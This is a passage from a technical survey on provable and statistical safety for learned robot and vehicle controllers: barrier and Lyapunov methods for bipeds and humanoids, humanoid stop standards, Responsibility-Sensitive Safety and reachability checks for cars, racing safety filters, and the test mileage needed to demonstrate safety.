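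Doubling every mass and inertia does not change the zero dynamics, because it doubles every term in the equation for the angle without a motor and the factor of two cancels. The planned gait is therefore still a gait of the heavier robot, much as the rimless wheel's return map does not depend on its mass. Extra weight on the torso alone does change the zero dynamics, so that test is more convincing evidence of robustness. On the stepping stones, however, when the rest of the robot had its original weight, the controller reportedly worked only with loads between 43 and 72 kg. It had trained on a heavy robot, and its corrections were probably too large for a lightly loaded one.

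### Stepping stones on hardware

Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues then tested learned barrier corrections on AMBER-3M, a planar robot that is 137 cm tall and weighs 22 kg. Random exploration could make such a robot fall, so they did not try to separate a from b. Instead, their network learned the total error in h′ under the current controller. They then computed a new controller, let the robot walk again and repeated the process.

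In the scalar example, the same procedure gives u = −2.3x after the first round, then −2.95x and −3.28x, and approaches the correct −3.6x. It works there because the real motor is weaker than the model assumes. If the motor were more than twice as strong, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues leave the question of when their algorithm converges to future work, but it did reduce the errors in both of their tests:

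| Test | Specified stone width | Model error | Worst barrier violation before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 4 cm | Limb inertias ten times too low | 2.0 cm | 0.3 cm, after three rounds |
| AMBER-3M | 8 cm | Joint friction, inexact masses and inertias | 9.2 cm | 1.9 cm, after two rounds |

In the simulation, the uncorrected robot missed a stone and fell. A controller that subtracted a fixed worst-case error kept the robot on the stones, but it bent the torso too far and put the feet down hard.

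The guarantee that survives is weaker than the original one. Instead of h ≥ 0, it states that the robot stays where

h(x) + γ(e) ≥ 0

Here e is the largest remaining error in the learned estimate of h′, and γ(e) grows with e. For a simple barrier condition h′ ≥ −αh, γ(e) is e/α, so with α = 10 per second an error of 0.2 m/s allows a violation of 2 cm. The team made the physical stones 10 cm wide to allow for this, but that adds only 1 cm on each side, less than the worst violation of 1.9 cm. AMBER-3M still crossed the stones, possibly because that violation occurred before landing, when the barrier is stricter than the task requires.

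As with Neural Lander's error bound, the recorded data may understate e, but Gaussian processes can quantify this risk. *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) requires the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability at each moment until the next command, which makes the program somewhat harder to solve. *Safe Control of Robotic Systems under Uncertainty* (Castaneda Garcia-Rozas, 2023) develops related methods and tests one on a simulated RABBIT. These methods can also check whether the robot has enough data to guarantee safety or needs new measurements.

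None of these corrections fixes an error in the zero dynamics. A perfect estimate of V′ lets the motors hold every joint to the planned motion, but the motion of the angle without a motor still depends on the robot's real mass distribution. If that distribution differs from the model's, λ and W change, and the planned motion may no longer carry the robot into the next step. A complete proof for the real robot would have to bound this error too. *Neural Gaits* (2022) brings learning closer to this problem by combining barrier functions, machine learning and zero dynamics to generate the walking motion itself. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) uses predictions from one step to the next in reinforcement learning.

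## Humanoid robots that learn to walk in simulation

The gait proofs start from a model and a planned gait, and they cover robots with few joints. Most humanoids now walk using neural networks trained by trial and error in a simulator. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call this the de facto method for humanoid walking and point out that it lacks a stability analysis.

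### Thousands of simulated robots

*CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid that is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 40 kg. The network receives the joint angles and velocities, the body's rotation rate, the direction of gravity, the previous command, a clock signal for the gait and the desired walking speed. It outputs target angles for the joints fifty times a second, and simple feedback loops drive the motors towards them.

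A graphics processor simulates thousands of robots at once. With 4,096 copies, one second of simulated time yields 68 minutes of experience, and falls damage no hardware. For example, the robots earn reward for matching the desired speed and lose some for using too much torque. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward still to come. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, makes a command more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The critic can use information that a real robot lacks, such as exact foot velocities, because the critic is used only during training.

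No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so the training program gives the copies different physics. Li and colleagues vary the masses, the centre of mass and the friction, and they push the robots at fixed intervals. The policy maximises an average over these variations:

E_ξ[Σ δᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ)]

where ξ is a random draw of the physics, r is the reward, and the discount factor δ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A policy that relied on one exact friction value would fail in most copies. If the real robot resembles some of them, the policy can often control it without further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer.

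This makes a policy robust, but, as with the helicopters, a good average does not rule out a crash. If the floor is slippery in 1 per cent of the copies, a policy that earns 100 points on normal floors and falls on slippery ones has a higher average than a cautious policy that earns 95 points everywhere, so training selects the riskier one. The real robot's properties may also lie outside the range randomized in simulation, and Castaneda Garcia-Rozas warns that simulated data may miss some of the complexities of real-world interaction. Today's verifiers also cannot easily check the finished network, because a G1 with 29 joints has 70 state variables.

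### How often learned walkers fall

In 2021 the biped Cassie, controlled by a learned policy from Oregon State University, ran five kilometres outdoors in just over 53 minutes. It fell twice, once because it took a turn too fast and once because its computer overheated, a failure that a stability proof for the policy would not have covered. Two falls in five kilometres give a 95 per cent confidence interval of one fall every 700 metres to one every 20 kilometres.

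*Real-world humanoid locomotion with reinforcement learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reported no falls during a week of full-day outdoor tests with Digit, a full-size humanoid. If Digit walked for 40 hours that week, a rate above one fall in 13 hours would be implausible by the 3/n rule.

More recent tests are shorter. Li and colleagues' G1 walked a quarter of a mile over concrete, tiles and mild ramps without a failure. By the same rule, this result is still compatible with a fall about every 130 metres. In *Chasing Stability*, Olkin, Li and colleagues (2025) had a G1 run on a treadmill at about 2.2 m/s while they threw dodge balls at it and sent wooden planks towards its feet. The robot recovered from all six disturbances pictured in the paper. These examples show that recovery is possible, but estimating a failure rate would require knowing the total number of attempts.

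None of the 2025 and 2026 humanoid experiments discussed here includes a figure for falls per hour. A team would need 3,000 hours without a fall to support a claim of fewer than one fall per 1,000 hours at 95 per cent confidence.

### Lyapunov functions in the reward

Aaron Ames, who helped to prove the convergence theorem behind MABEL's gait controller, now works with a group at Caltech that builds Lyapunov functions into the reward. As with MABEL, V is a quadratic function of the errors in position and velocity relative to a reference gait. Li and colleagues reward the robot with

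w₁ exp(−V/σ₁) − w₂ clip((V′ + λV)/σ₂, 0, 1)

where "clip" limits a value to the range from 0 to 1, and the weights w and scales σ are positive. The exponential is largest on the reference gait. The penalty applies when V shrinks more slowly than the rate λ demands. Suppose that V = 1 and λ = 2 per second. A robot whose V falls at 3 per second pays no penalty, but one whose V falls at 1 per second does. An ordinary tracking reward would score both the same, because it considers only the present error.

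The reference gait comes from either hybrid zero dynamics or a linear inverted pendulum model, which treats the robot as a mass at constant height on massless legs. The policy needs neither after training. V is a control Lyapunov function for a model in which the motors directly control the acceleration of every tracked quantity, but not necessarily for the G1.

On the real G1, the policy tracked its speed about equally well with and without 3.55 kg in a backpack. A baseline policy with a hand-tuned reward drifted off course under this load and hit a table. The baseline also had no reference gait, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the Lyapunov function. Li and colleagues tested the penalty more directly in simulation by removing it and changing nothing else. With or without it, the policy followed the commands reasonably well, but the penalty reduced the remaining error in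 steady walking.

In *Chasing Stability*, the group extended the method to running, in which both feet leave the ground. In simulation, a reference gait that satisfied the robot's full dynamics gave about 1.7 times better tracking than one based on geometry alone.

In 2026, Olkin and colleagues proved a theorem for an idealised version of the method. They replace the reward with a cost

ℓ = βV + ρ max(0, V′ + λV)

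where β and ρ are positive weights. Let J be the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve from a given state, with future costs discounted at the rate γ. They assume that some controller can make V decay at the rate λ or faster. This controller pays no penalty and its total cost is at most βV/(γ + λ), so J cannot be higher than that. Under the best policy,

J′ = γJ − ℓ ≤ γJ − βV ≤ γJ − (γ + λ)J = −λJ

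J is therefore a Lyapunov function. If the controlled motion is also smooth enough, the state converges exponentially to its target from nearby starting points.

The derivation shows why a cost based on V can produce a stable controller. It works equally well with ρ = 0, so it does not explain why the penalty improved tracking in the simulation.

In practice, the group uses the exponential reward β exp(−V/σ²), which is almost flat far from the target, so the theorem requires a further condition. For a discount factor of 0.99, a required decrease of 5 per cent per step and no other penalties, this condition holds only up to about V = 1.8σ². Extra penalties, for example on large commands, can shrink this region.

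The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, whereas training finds an approximation. Olkin and colleagues prove that the state still ends up near its target if the learned commands stay within a fixed distance of the best ones. For a large trained network, nobody knows how far the commands are from the best ones. Olkin and colleagues leave foot impacts, the structure of the network and the random commands during training to future work. A policy for a point mass satisfied their bound from 2,000 random starting states. They also trained a G1 policy that converged from standing to a steady gait, but the theorem does not cover a repeating motion with impacts.

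### Barrier filters around a walking policy

The same group uses barrier functions to prevent collisions. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, leave the walking policy unchanged and filter the velocity command that it receives. Their model describes only the robot's position on the floor and its heading:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt(uₖ + dₖ)

Here u is the commanded velocity and d is the random error with which the robot follows it. A neural network learned the distribution of d from about six minutes of walking. The filter then looks for the smallest change to the command that satisfies

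E[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ αh(xₖ)

where h is a smoothed measure of the distance to the obstacle and α lies between 0 and 1.

Given this condition, a theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that h becomes negative within K steps. The theorem requires limits on the variance of h and on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step. For example, suppose h starts at 5, α is 0.95 and K is 10. If the variance stays below 0.1 and h never falls more than 1 below its expected value, the probability is at most about 8 per cent.

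These probabilities add up over a longer walk. Ten time steps lasted a tenth of a second in the team's simulation, so a limit of 1 per cent for every ten steps would reach 100 per cent after ten seconds and guarantee nothing. The simulated robot violated the constraint much less often than the limit allowed, so the calculation is probably very cautious.

With an ordinary barrier filter that left out d, a real G1 either hit an obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With SHIELD, it passed the obstacle without contact, and it also avoided pedestrians outdoors. The proof covers collisions with a single obstacle. It does not cover balance, so a robot that had fallen over next to the obstacle could still satisfy h ≥ 0.

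A filter on the robot needs computing time and reliable position estimates, so *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses one only during training. The proof covers a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly. If a command violates the barrier condition h′ ≥ −αh, the filter adds just enough velocity away from the obstacle to satisfy it. With h = 0.5 metres and α = 1 per second, a command of 0.8 m/s straight towards an obstacle becomes 0.5 m/s. The learner also loses reward when the filter intervenes.

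The group proves that the filter keeps such a point robot safe in a simulator, up to an error that vanishes as the time steps shrink. The proof requires an active filter, so it does not apply to the network that later walks without one. Evidence about that network has to come from tests. In 1,000 random simulated courses for a point robot, the success rates were:

| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
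|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Training with the filter alone produced a policy that worked well only with the filter. Even after training with both, switching the filter off raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. The resulting success rate of 92.7 per cent was so close to the 91.9 per cent it was compared with that the difference could be chance. The combined training had a clearer lead when random disturbances affected the motion, with a success rate of 91.7 per cent against 87.6.

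For stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The real G1 climbed steps 30 cm high without a filter, whereas with a policy trained without the barrier, the robot caught its feet and stumbled. The G1 also steered around obstacles when its velocity command would have taken it straight into them.

Filters can also protect the arms and the rest of the body. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes tests on TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid about 1.8 metres tall. The filter solves a quadratic program 2,000 times a second. The controller it filters is an optimisation program, not a learned policy. The filter uses the robot's geometry, and the experiments tested whether the protection carries over to the robot's full dynamics.

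### Why cutting the power is not safe

When someone presses the emergency stop on an industrial robot arm, switches cut the power and brakes hold the joints. A standing biped remains in a safe set only as long as its controller works, so it falls when the power is cut. If a G1 topples like a rigid rod, its head hits the floor at about 6 m/s. The usual standards assume that a machine without power is safe, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

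The standard EN 60204-1 distinguishes three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop halts the machine under power and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop halts it and leaves the power on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare a humanoid's controlled halt to category 1, but a robot that has to keep balancing afterwards seems closer to category 2.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a G1 picked up and put down a one-inch cube. A light curtain guarded the open side. If a person or the robot interrupted the beams, a fail-safe controller sent a stop command by radio, and software on the robot instructed the walking policy to stand still. The robot was also meant to stand still if the radio link failed.

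Existing standards cover everything up to the radio command. In a comparable Siemens system, the sensors and control logic together fail dangerously about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. No such figure exists for the G1's response to the command. The robot's on-board computer has no safety rating, and the stop depends on the same balancing policy that may have caused the emergency.

Performance level e, the highest in the standard ISO 13849-1, requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Supporting that figure through testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or 3,400 years of continuous operation with one robot.

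A biped may also need longer to stop because it has to put down a raised foot first. A step in the gait of Li and colleagues lasts 0.4 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s comes 64 cm closer. If the robot has to finish a step before it can stop, the light curtain must be that much further away. Ding and colleagues also mention a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before it is too late. The monitor resembles a reachability filter, but it estimates a probability instead of computing a safe set.

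ISO, the international standards body, is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. It was a working draft in 2025, and in August 2026 Ding and colleagues still found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids. The IEEE, an engineering association, set up a Humanoid Study Group to identify missing standards. The group's 2025 report covered classification, stability and interaction with people, and called for measurable stability criteria and test methods. Common tests would let buyers and regulators compare robots' fall rates, which they cannot do with separate demonstrations on treadmills, stairs and ramps.

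## Driving planners proved to keep a safe distance

Unlike a humanoid, a car can stop in an emergency without the risk of falling over, but other drivers can still hit it. In the proofs about flight and walking, the disturbance was wind, friction or model error, and the designer could assume a limit on it. On a road, the disturbance also includes what other drivers do. If the designer allows for everything they are physically able to do, hardly any state on a public road is safe.

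Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) illustrate this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* with a car surrounded by other cars. If one of them swerves into it, the car cannot avoid the collision by steering or braking. A planner could avoid such positions only by keeping off every highway with more than two lanes, which they equate with "staying in the parking lot".

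The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They replaced the impossible requirement with a weaker one, that the car must never cause a collision and must be careful enough to make up for others' reasonable mistakes. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the duty of care in tort law into formulas. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) points out that Matthias Althoff's group makes a similar concession when it checks driving plans with reachable sets, by leaving out any behaviour that would make the other driver solely responsible for an accident. Both approaches prove that the car will not collide as long as other road users stay within stated limits.

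### The safe following distance

The simplest case is a single lane in which nobody reverses. A car drives at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f. The proof uses four parameters:

- ρ, the response time of the car behind
- a, the most it may accelerate during that time
- b_r, the braking it guarantees afterwards
- b_f, the hardest braking it expects from the car in front

In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_f and stops after v_f²/(2b_f). Meanwhile the rear car accelerates for the whole response time, covers v_r ρ + aρ²/2, and reaches the speed v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_r until it stops. The gap must be at least as large as the difference between the two distances:

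d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. With a stationary front car and no response time, only v_r²/(2b_r) remains, the formula for the cart that rolls towards a wall.

Comparing only the stopping points is enough if b_f is larger than b_r. After the two cars reach equal speed, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Without this condition, the formula can fail. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_r = 8 m/s² and b_f = 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the gap shrinks by 2.4 metres before the rear car has slowed to the front car's speed.

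Now let b_r be 4 m/s² and b_f be 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres during the response time and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 43.2 metres. Other choices give very different results:

| Rear car's guaranteed braking | Front car's hardest braking | Safe distance at 20 m/s | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 2.2 s |
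| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23.9 m | 1.2 s |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | 2.4 s |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 68.2 m | 3.4 s |

The proof is valid in every row, but it guarantees safety only if the parameters are right. Suppose the car keeps 23.9 metres because its designer expects it to brake at 6 m/s², but its worn brakes manage only 4. In the worst case, it hits the front car at about 12 m/s. If it keeps 43.2 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the impact speed is about 6 m/s.

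Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what every driver may assume about the others. The values can differ between people and computers, which react faster, and between dry and icy roads. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake, but does not specify the numbers.

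### From a distance to a proof about the whole journey

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then make the "proper response". For the first ρ seconds, it may accelerate at a rate of at most a. After that, it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still in a dangerous situation, it must not start moving.

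The proof divides the journey into intervals. The car sets off with a safe gap, and no collision can happen while the gap stays safe. When the gap first becomes too small, it is still just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The interval ends when the gap is safe again, or when a car that has had to stop can safely set off. The same argument then covers the next interval, so the planner never has to predict the whole journey.

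The argument holds however the planner chooses its commands while the gap is safe, so a planner can use reinforcement learning to learn to drive smoothly and make progress, with the proper response as its safety filter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formulate their driving policy as a reinforcement learning problem and expect the safety limits to matter only in extreme cases.

In *Minimum safe distance*, Braun (2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation of d and credited an engineer at a parts supplier with finding it. A computer can check such a proof more reliably than a person can. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that cars following the longitudinal rule do not collide. The researchers also translated the verified model into Python while preserving the proof, and used monitors to detect when a simulated car departed from the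 model's equations of motion.

On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it. RSS defines a safe sideways distance in the same way, with limits on sideways acceleration and braking. If two cars were side by side when the danger arose, each must stop moving towards the other. If one was behind the other, the rear car must brake.

A car calculates these limits separately for each neighbour and obeys the strictest. This works because the rules never conflict. If a front car had to speed up whenever another car approached too fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for that car and brake for the one ahead at the same time.

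Some rules apply when others make mistakes. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough room. When another driver fails to give the proper response, the car must avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions would occur if every road user followed the rules. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* makes the stronger-sounding claim that a car with RSS "will never cause an accident". This is true only if the car's sensors, brakes and parameters are as good as the model assumes, and if "cause" means breaking one of the model's rules.

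### Checking a plan against every legal motion

RSS uses formulas to evaluate a few worst cases for each neighbouring vehicle. Althoff's method instead calculates everywhere that other road users could reach, and checks the car's plan against those areas while it drives. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes the prediction as computing the space that another car might occupy, then removing the parts that it could occupy only by breaking traffic rules.

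Suppose a car ahead is moving at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². It will have moved between 11 and 16.5 metres after one second, and between 14 and 36 metres after two. If 15 m/s is also the speed limit and the driver obeys it, the car will have moved at most 30 metres after two seconds, so the computer can discard any positions beyond that.

Cutting illegal areas out of the final set leaves in positions that are legal themselves but can't be reached legally. In a no-passing zone, for example, it keeps a position in the correct lane even if a car could reach it only by illegally overtaking another. The 2023 method takes the car's motion into account and gets a smaller set that still contains every legal movement, which leaves the planner more room.

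The plan passes if the area the car will cover never overlaps the area anyone else might occupy at the same moment. But a plan that is safe for two seconds might end just before an unavoidable crash, so each plan also needs a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop at the side of the road. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every component that proposes a manoeuvre to supply both an intended and a fail-safe trajectory, and checks the fail-safe one against the worst-case movements of other road users.

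*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) relies on the same argument as the predictive filter. The car follows a new trajectory only if it leaves the car with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre. If the planner finds no such trajectory, the car carries out the previous fail-safe manoeuvre, which must end in a state that stays safe.

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan included sensor noise, disturbances and uncertainty about the initial state in these sets. They tested the method in drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2020 Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Althoff published a version that works with any standard motion planner.

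According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020), the team tested the safety module in simulations that closely reflected everyday traffic. The module prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not make its driving worse. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker of University College London described the result as collision-free travel "in certain specified road and traffic environments". That limit is fair because the simulations could test the method only in situations the team had included.

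Computation time also limits the method. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) reports a proof for a traffic scenario from the CommonRoad database with six other vehicles. The proof treated the car as a point mass, allowed for disturbances and measurement errors, and compared the car's reachable set with 170 forbidden areas that changed over time. Proving one trajectory safe took 64 seconds. A planner on the road has to decide within a fraction of a second, so it needs faster and usually coarser calculations. Coarser reachable sets can still keep the car safe, but they rule out more good plans.

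### Race cars that learn from their laps

An empty race track has no other vehicles to avoid, so the difficulty comes from the car's dynamics. Near the limit of grip, the sideways force from a tyre no longer grows in proportion to its slip, and a small error in the model can make the car hit the wall.

In *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017), a miniature race car learned this error from its own driving. It first drove 20 laps with a poorly tuned physical model, somewhat erratically and with several small collisions. A Gaussian process then learned from 325 measurements how the real speeds and turning rate differed from the predicted ones. Fifty times a second, the controller planned the next 0.6 seconds with the corrected model, and it narrowed the track wherever its prediction was uncertain. The results were:

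| | Physical model only | With learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Best lap time | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average model error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans finished within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The corrected car drove much more consistently and collided less, but the paper gives no count of collisions. The safety margin was also small. The controller narrowed the track by one standard deviation of the predicted position, which for a two-dimensional normal distribution guarantees only about 39 per cent coverage at each step, and it applied this margin to only the first 20 of the 30 planned steps. The better lap times are good evidence for the learned model, especially since the original was poor, but the experiment does not establish that the car will stay on the track with high probability.

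A car can also learn which states are safe from the laps it has completed. *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car* (2019) demonstrates this approach, called learning model predictive control, on the Berkeley Autonomous Race Car, a small research vehicle. Every plan must end in a state that the car reached on an earlier lap. The car could repeat the rest of that lap from there, so the states from earlier laps form the terminal set that a predictive controller needs. The planner minimises the time to reach such a state plus the time the car then took to finish the lap. With an exact model, lap times can never get worse, because the car can always repeat its previous lap. The real car used a model learned from data, so this argument holds only approximately.

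Both methods need a predictive controller to drive the car, but a predictive filter lets another driver control it. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) built one for a 1:28 scale car on a track 80 cm wide. The filter ran 80 times a second and planned backup trajectories of 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds. Its terminal set consisted of states near the centreline from which a simple controller could keep following the track.

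To find that set, they calculated steady driving at 21 curvatures, from a sharp left turn to a sharp right turn, and looked for one feedback law and one ellipsoid of states that worked for all of them. A second program then searched the ellipsoid for a state from which the nonlinear model would leave it, and found none in 1,000 attempts from random starting points. This is strong evidence, but unlike the verifiers for neural certificates, such a search can miss a violation.

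In one test, a person with a joystick deliberately failed to steer round corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter kept the car on the track throughout the plotted lap, while following the driver's commands whenever it could. In another test, a neural network learned to race by imitating a slower but better planner, which supplied the right commands for the states the network had visited. At first the network's commands would have cut corners, and the filter intervened often. After a few rounds, the filter made almost no major interventions, and the car followed the planner's racing line more closely. Tearle and colleagues report neither lap times nor the number of violations.

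The guarantee is not strict, as they acknowledge. The terminal set is valid on stretches of constant curvature but not where a straight meets a bend. They also let the optimiser violate the track limits and the terminal condition, with a penalty, so it would always find a solution. MABEL's controller relaxed its Lyapunov condition for the same reason. Such a filter may work very well in practice, but the proof no longer covers the car when the optimiser violates these constraints.

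Later work has applied predictive filters to other driving tasks, such as controlling a drifting car in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025). *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a filter only in training, as CBF-RL did for humanoids. The filter tests 57 commands around the one the network proposes. It accepts a command if the car could then brake and steer back to the centreline without leaving a slightly narrowed track during the next 15 steps. Training alternates between making the network imitate an expert and moving its commands towards the accepted ones. The trained network then races without the filter, from 120 starting states for up to 12 laps. The method aims to combine the lap time of plain imitation with the safety of the filtered expert.

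### A language model that chooses the manoeuvre

A learned driving planner has to choose between manoeuvres such as following, overtaking and stopping. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to make this choice and checks it with reachability analysis, which calculates the states the car can reach during the manoeuvre. The analysis removes states that other road users might occupy and those that violate the safe-distance rule. If none remain, the car cannot carry out the manoeuvre safely.

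SanDRA uses other vehicles' most likely trajectories to check traffic rules, and sets of all their permitted movements to prevent collisions. If another vehicle does something unlikely but legal, the car may break a traffic rule, but the collision check still applies. In parallel, the computer calculates fail-safe trajectories that lead to a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. The guarantee comes entirely from these calculations and does not depend on the language model reasoning soundly. A poor choice of manoeuvre can still make the car slow or awkward.

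The same check could be added to an end-to-end driver, a single network that turns camera images directly into a trajectory or steering commands. But the check needs a list of the surrounding vehicles with their positions and speeds, which such a network may not produce. The car would then need a second perception system to supply the list, and the proof would depend on that system instead of the network.

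### Wrong measurements and hidden cars

Perception errors are the most serious objection to all these proofs. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, but the rear car measures the front car's speed as 21 m/s. With the parameters from the first row of the following-distance table, it calculates a safe gap of 40.6 metres instead of 43.2. In the worst case it hits the front car at 4.5 m/s. Althoff and Dolan address this by enlarging the sets by the largest expected measurement error. That works for inaccurate measurements, but not for a car that the sensors miss altogether, because there is no set to enlarge.

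Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems must be able to detect every object. Their target is one fatality in 10⁹ hours of driving, and they argue that about 10⁵ hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensing. The arithmetic is plausible if the systems fail independently. Each then needs a dangerous failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, since the product of two such rates is about 10⁻⁹. By the 3/n rule, roughly 95,000 hours without such a failure would support that figure. But if heavy rain or some other common cause makes both systems fail together in 1 per cent of one system's failures, the joint rate is about 300 times the target. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites later work that extends RSS to uncertain perception.

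Even perfect sensors can't see through a building or a parked van. A car can allow for this by driving slowly enough to stop within the road it can see. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², a car with a clear view of 30 metres can go no faster than 13.6 m/s, or 49 km/h, if the hidden obstacle is stationary. But a hidden car may be moving, and a planner that had to allow for any speed could never pull out of a side road past a building. RSS therefore lets the planner assume that hidden road users keep to a reasonable speed, which depends on the type of road and who has priority.

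The vehicle in front can also hide an obstacle. Suppose the front car swerves at the last moment around a stationary car. The rear car kept the required 43.2 metres, so it is about 48 metres from the stationary car if the front car is 4.5 metres long. Travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres to stop, even without accelerating first, so it hits the stationary car at about 10 m/s unless it can brake harder or swerve as well. RSS permits this following distance because the rear car may assume that the front car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. The front car broke the rules but was not involved in the crash, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that nobody is clearly responsible.

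### Lawbreakers and excessive caution

Other road users speed, run red lights and cross where they should not. If a pedestrian steps into the road against a red light too late for a car to stop, the car can still injure them, although RSS does not hold it responsible. A planner can stop relying on an assumption once it detects that someone has violated it. This helps if there is still time to react, but the fail-safe manoeuvre the car has ready may depend on the same assumption.

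The designer could allow for more kinds of misconduct from the start, but the car would then drive more cautiously. A car that expects the one in front to stop instantly must stay 68 metres behind it at 20 m/s, and other drivers will keep moving into the gap. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to braking assistance for human drivers, stresses that overly defensive driving blocks traffic and so prevents widespread use. Its formal guarantee also holds only if all road users comply with RSS.

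The fail-safe manoeuvre involves a similar trade-off. Gentle braking is more comfortable for passengers, but at 20 m/s a stop at 4 m/s² takes five seconds, twice as long as one at 8 m/s². The computer has to predict the possible positions of other road users for all of that time, and these spread out so far that many reasonable plans fail the check. With harder braking, more plans pass and the car rarely has to use the manoeuvre, but it stops more abruptly when it does. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

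## Evidence from miles driven by autonomous cars

The proofs about following distance depend on the car's perception. Driverless taxis perceive the road using neural networks trained on recorded data, and there is no proof that these networks detect every road user. Companies therefore support their safety claims with crash rates from the road, simulated driving, and a safety case, which is a written argument that the car is safe enough to release.

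### How many miles a fleet needs

Suppose that deaths occur at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The probability that a fleet drives n miles without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below r, the fleet has to drive so far that a car with rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting there without a death. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

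n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r

which is also the origin of the 3/n rule. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to American roads. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, they used the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet then needs 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years.

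One death during testing raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes far more driving. The relative error of a count of N deaths is about 1.96/√N at 95 per cent confidence, so the estimate requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

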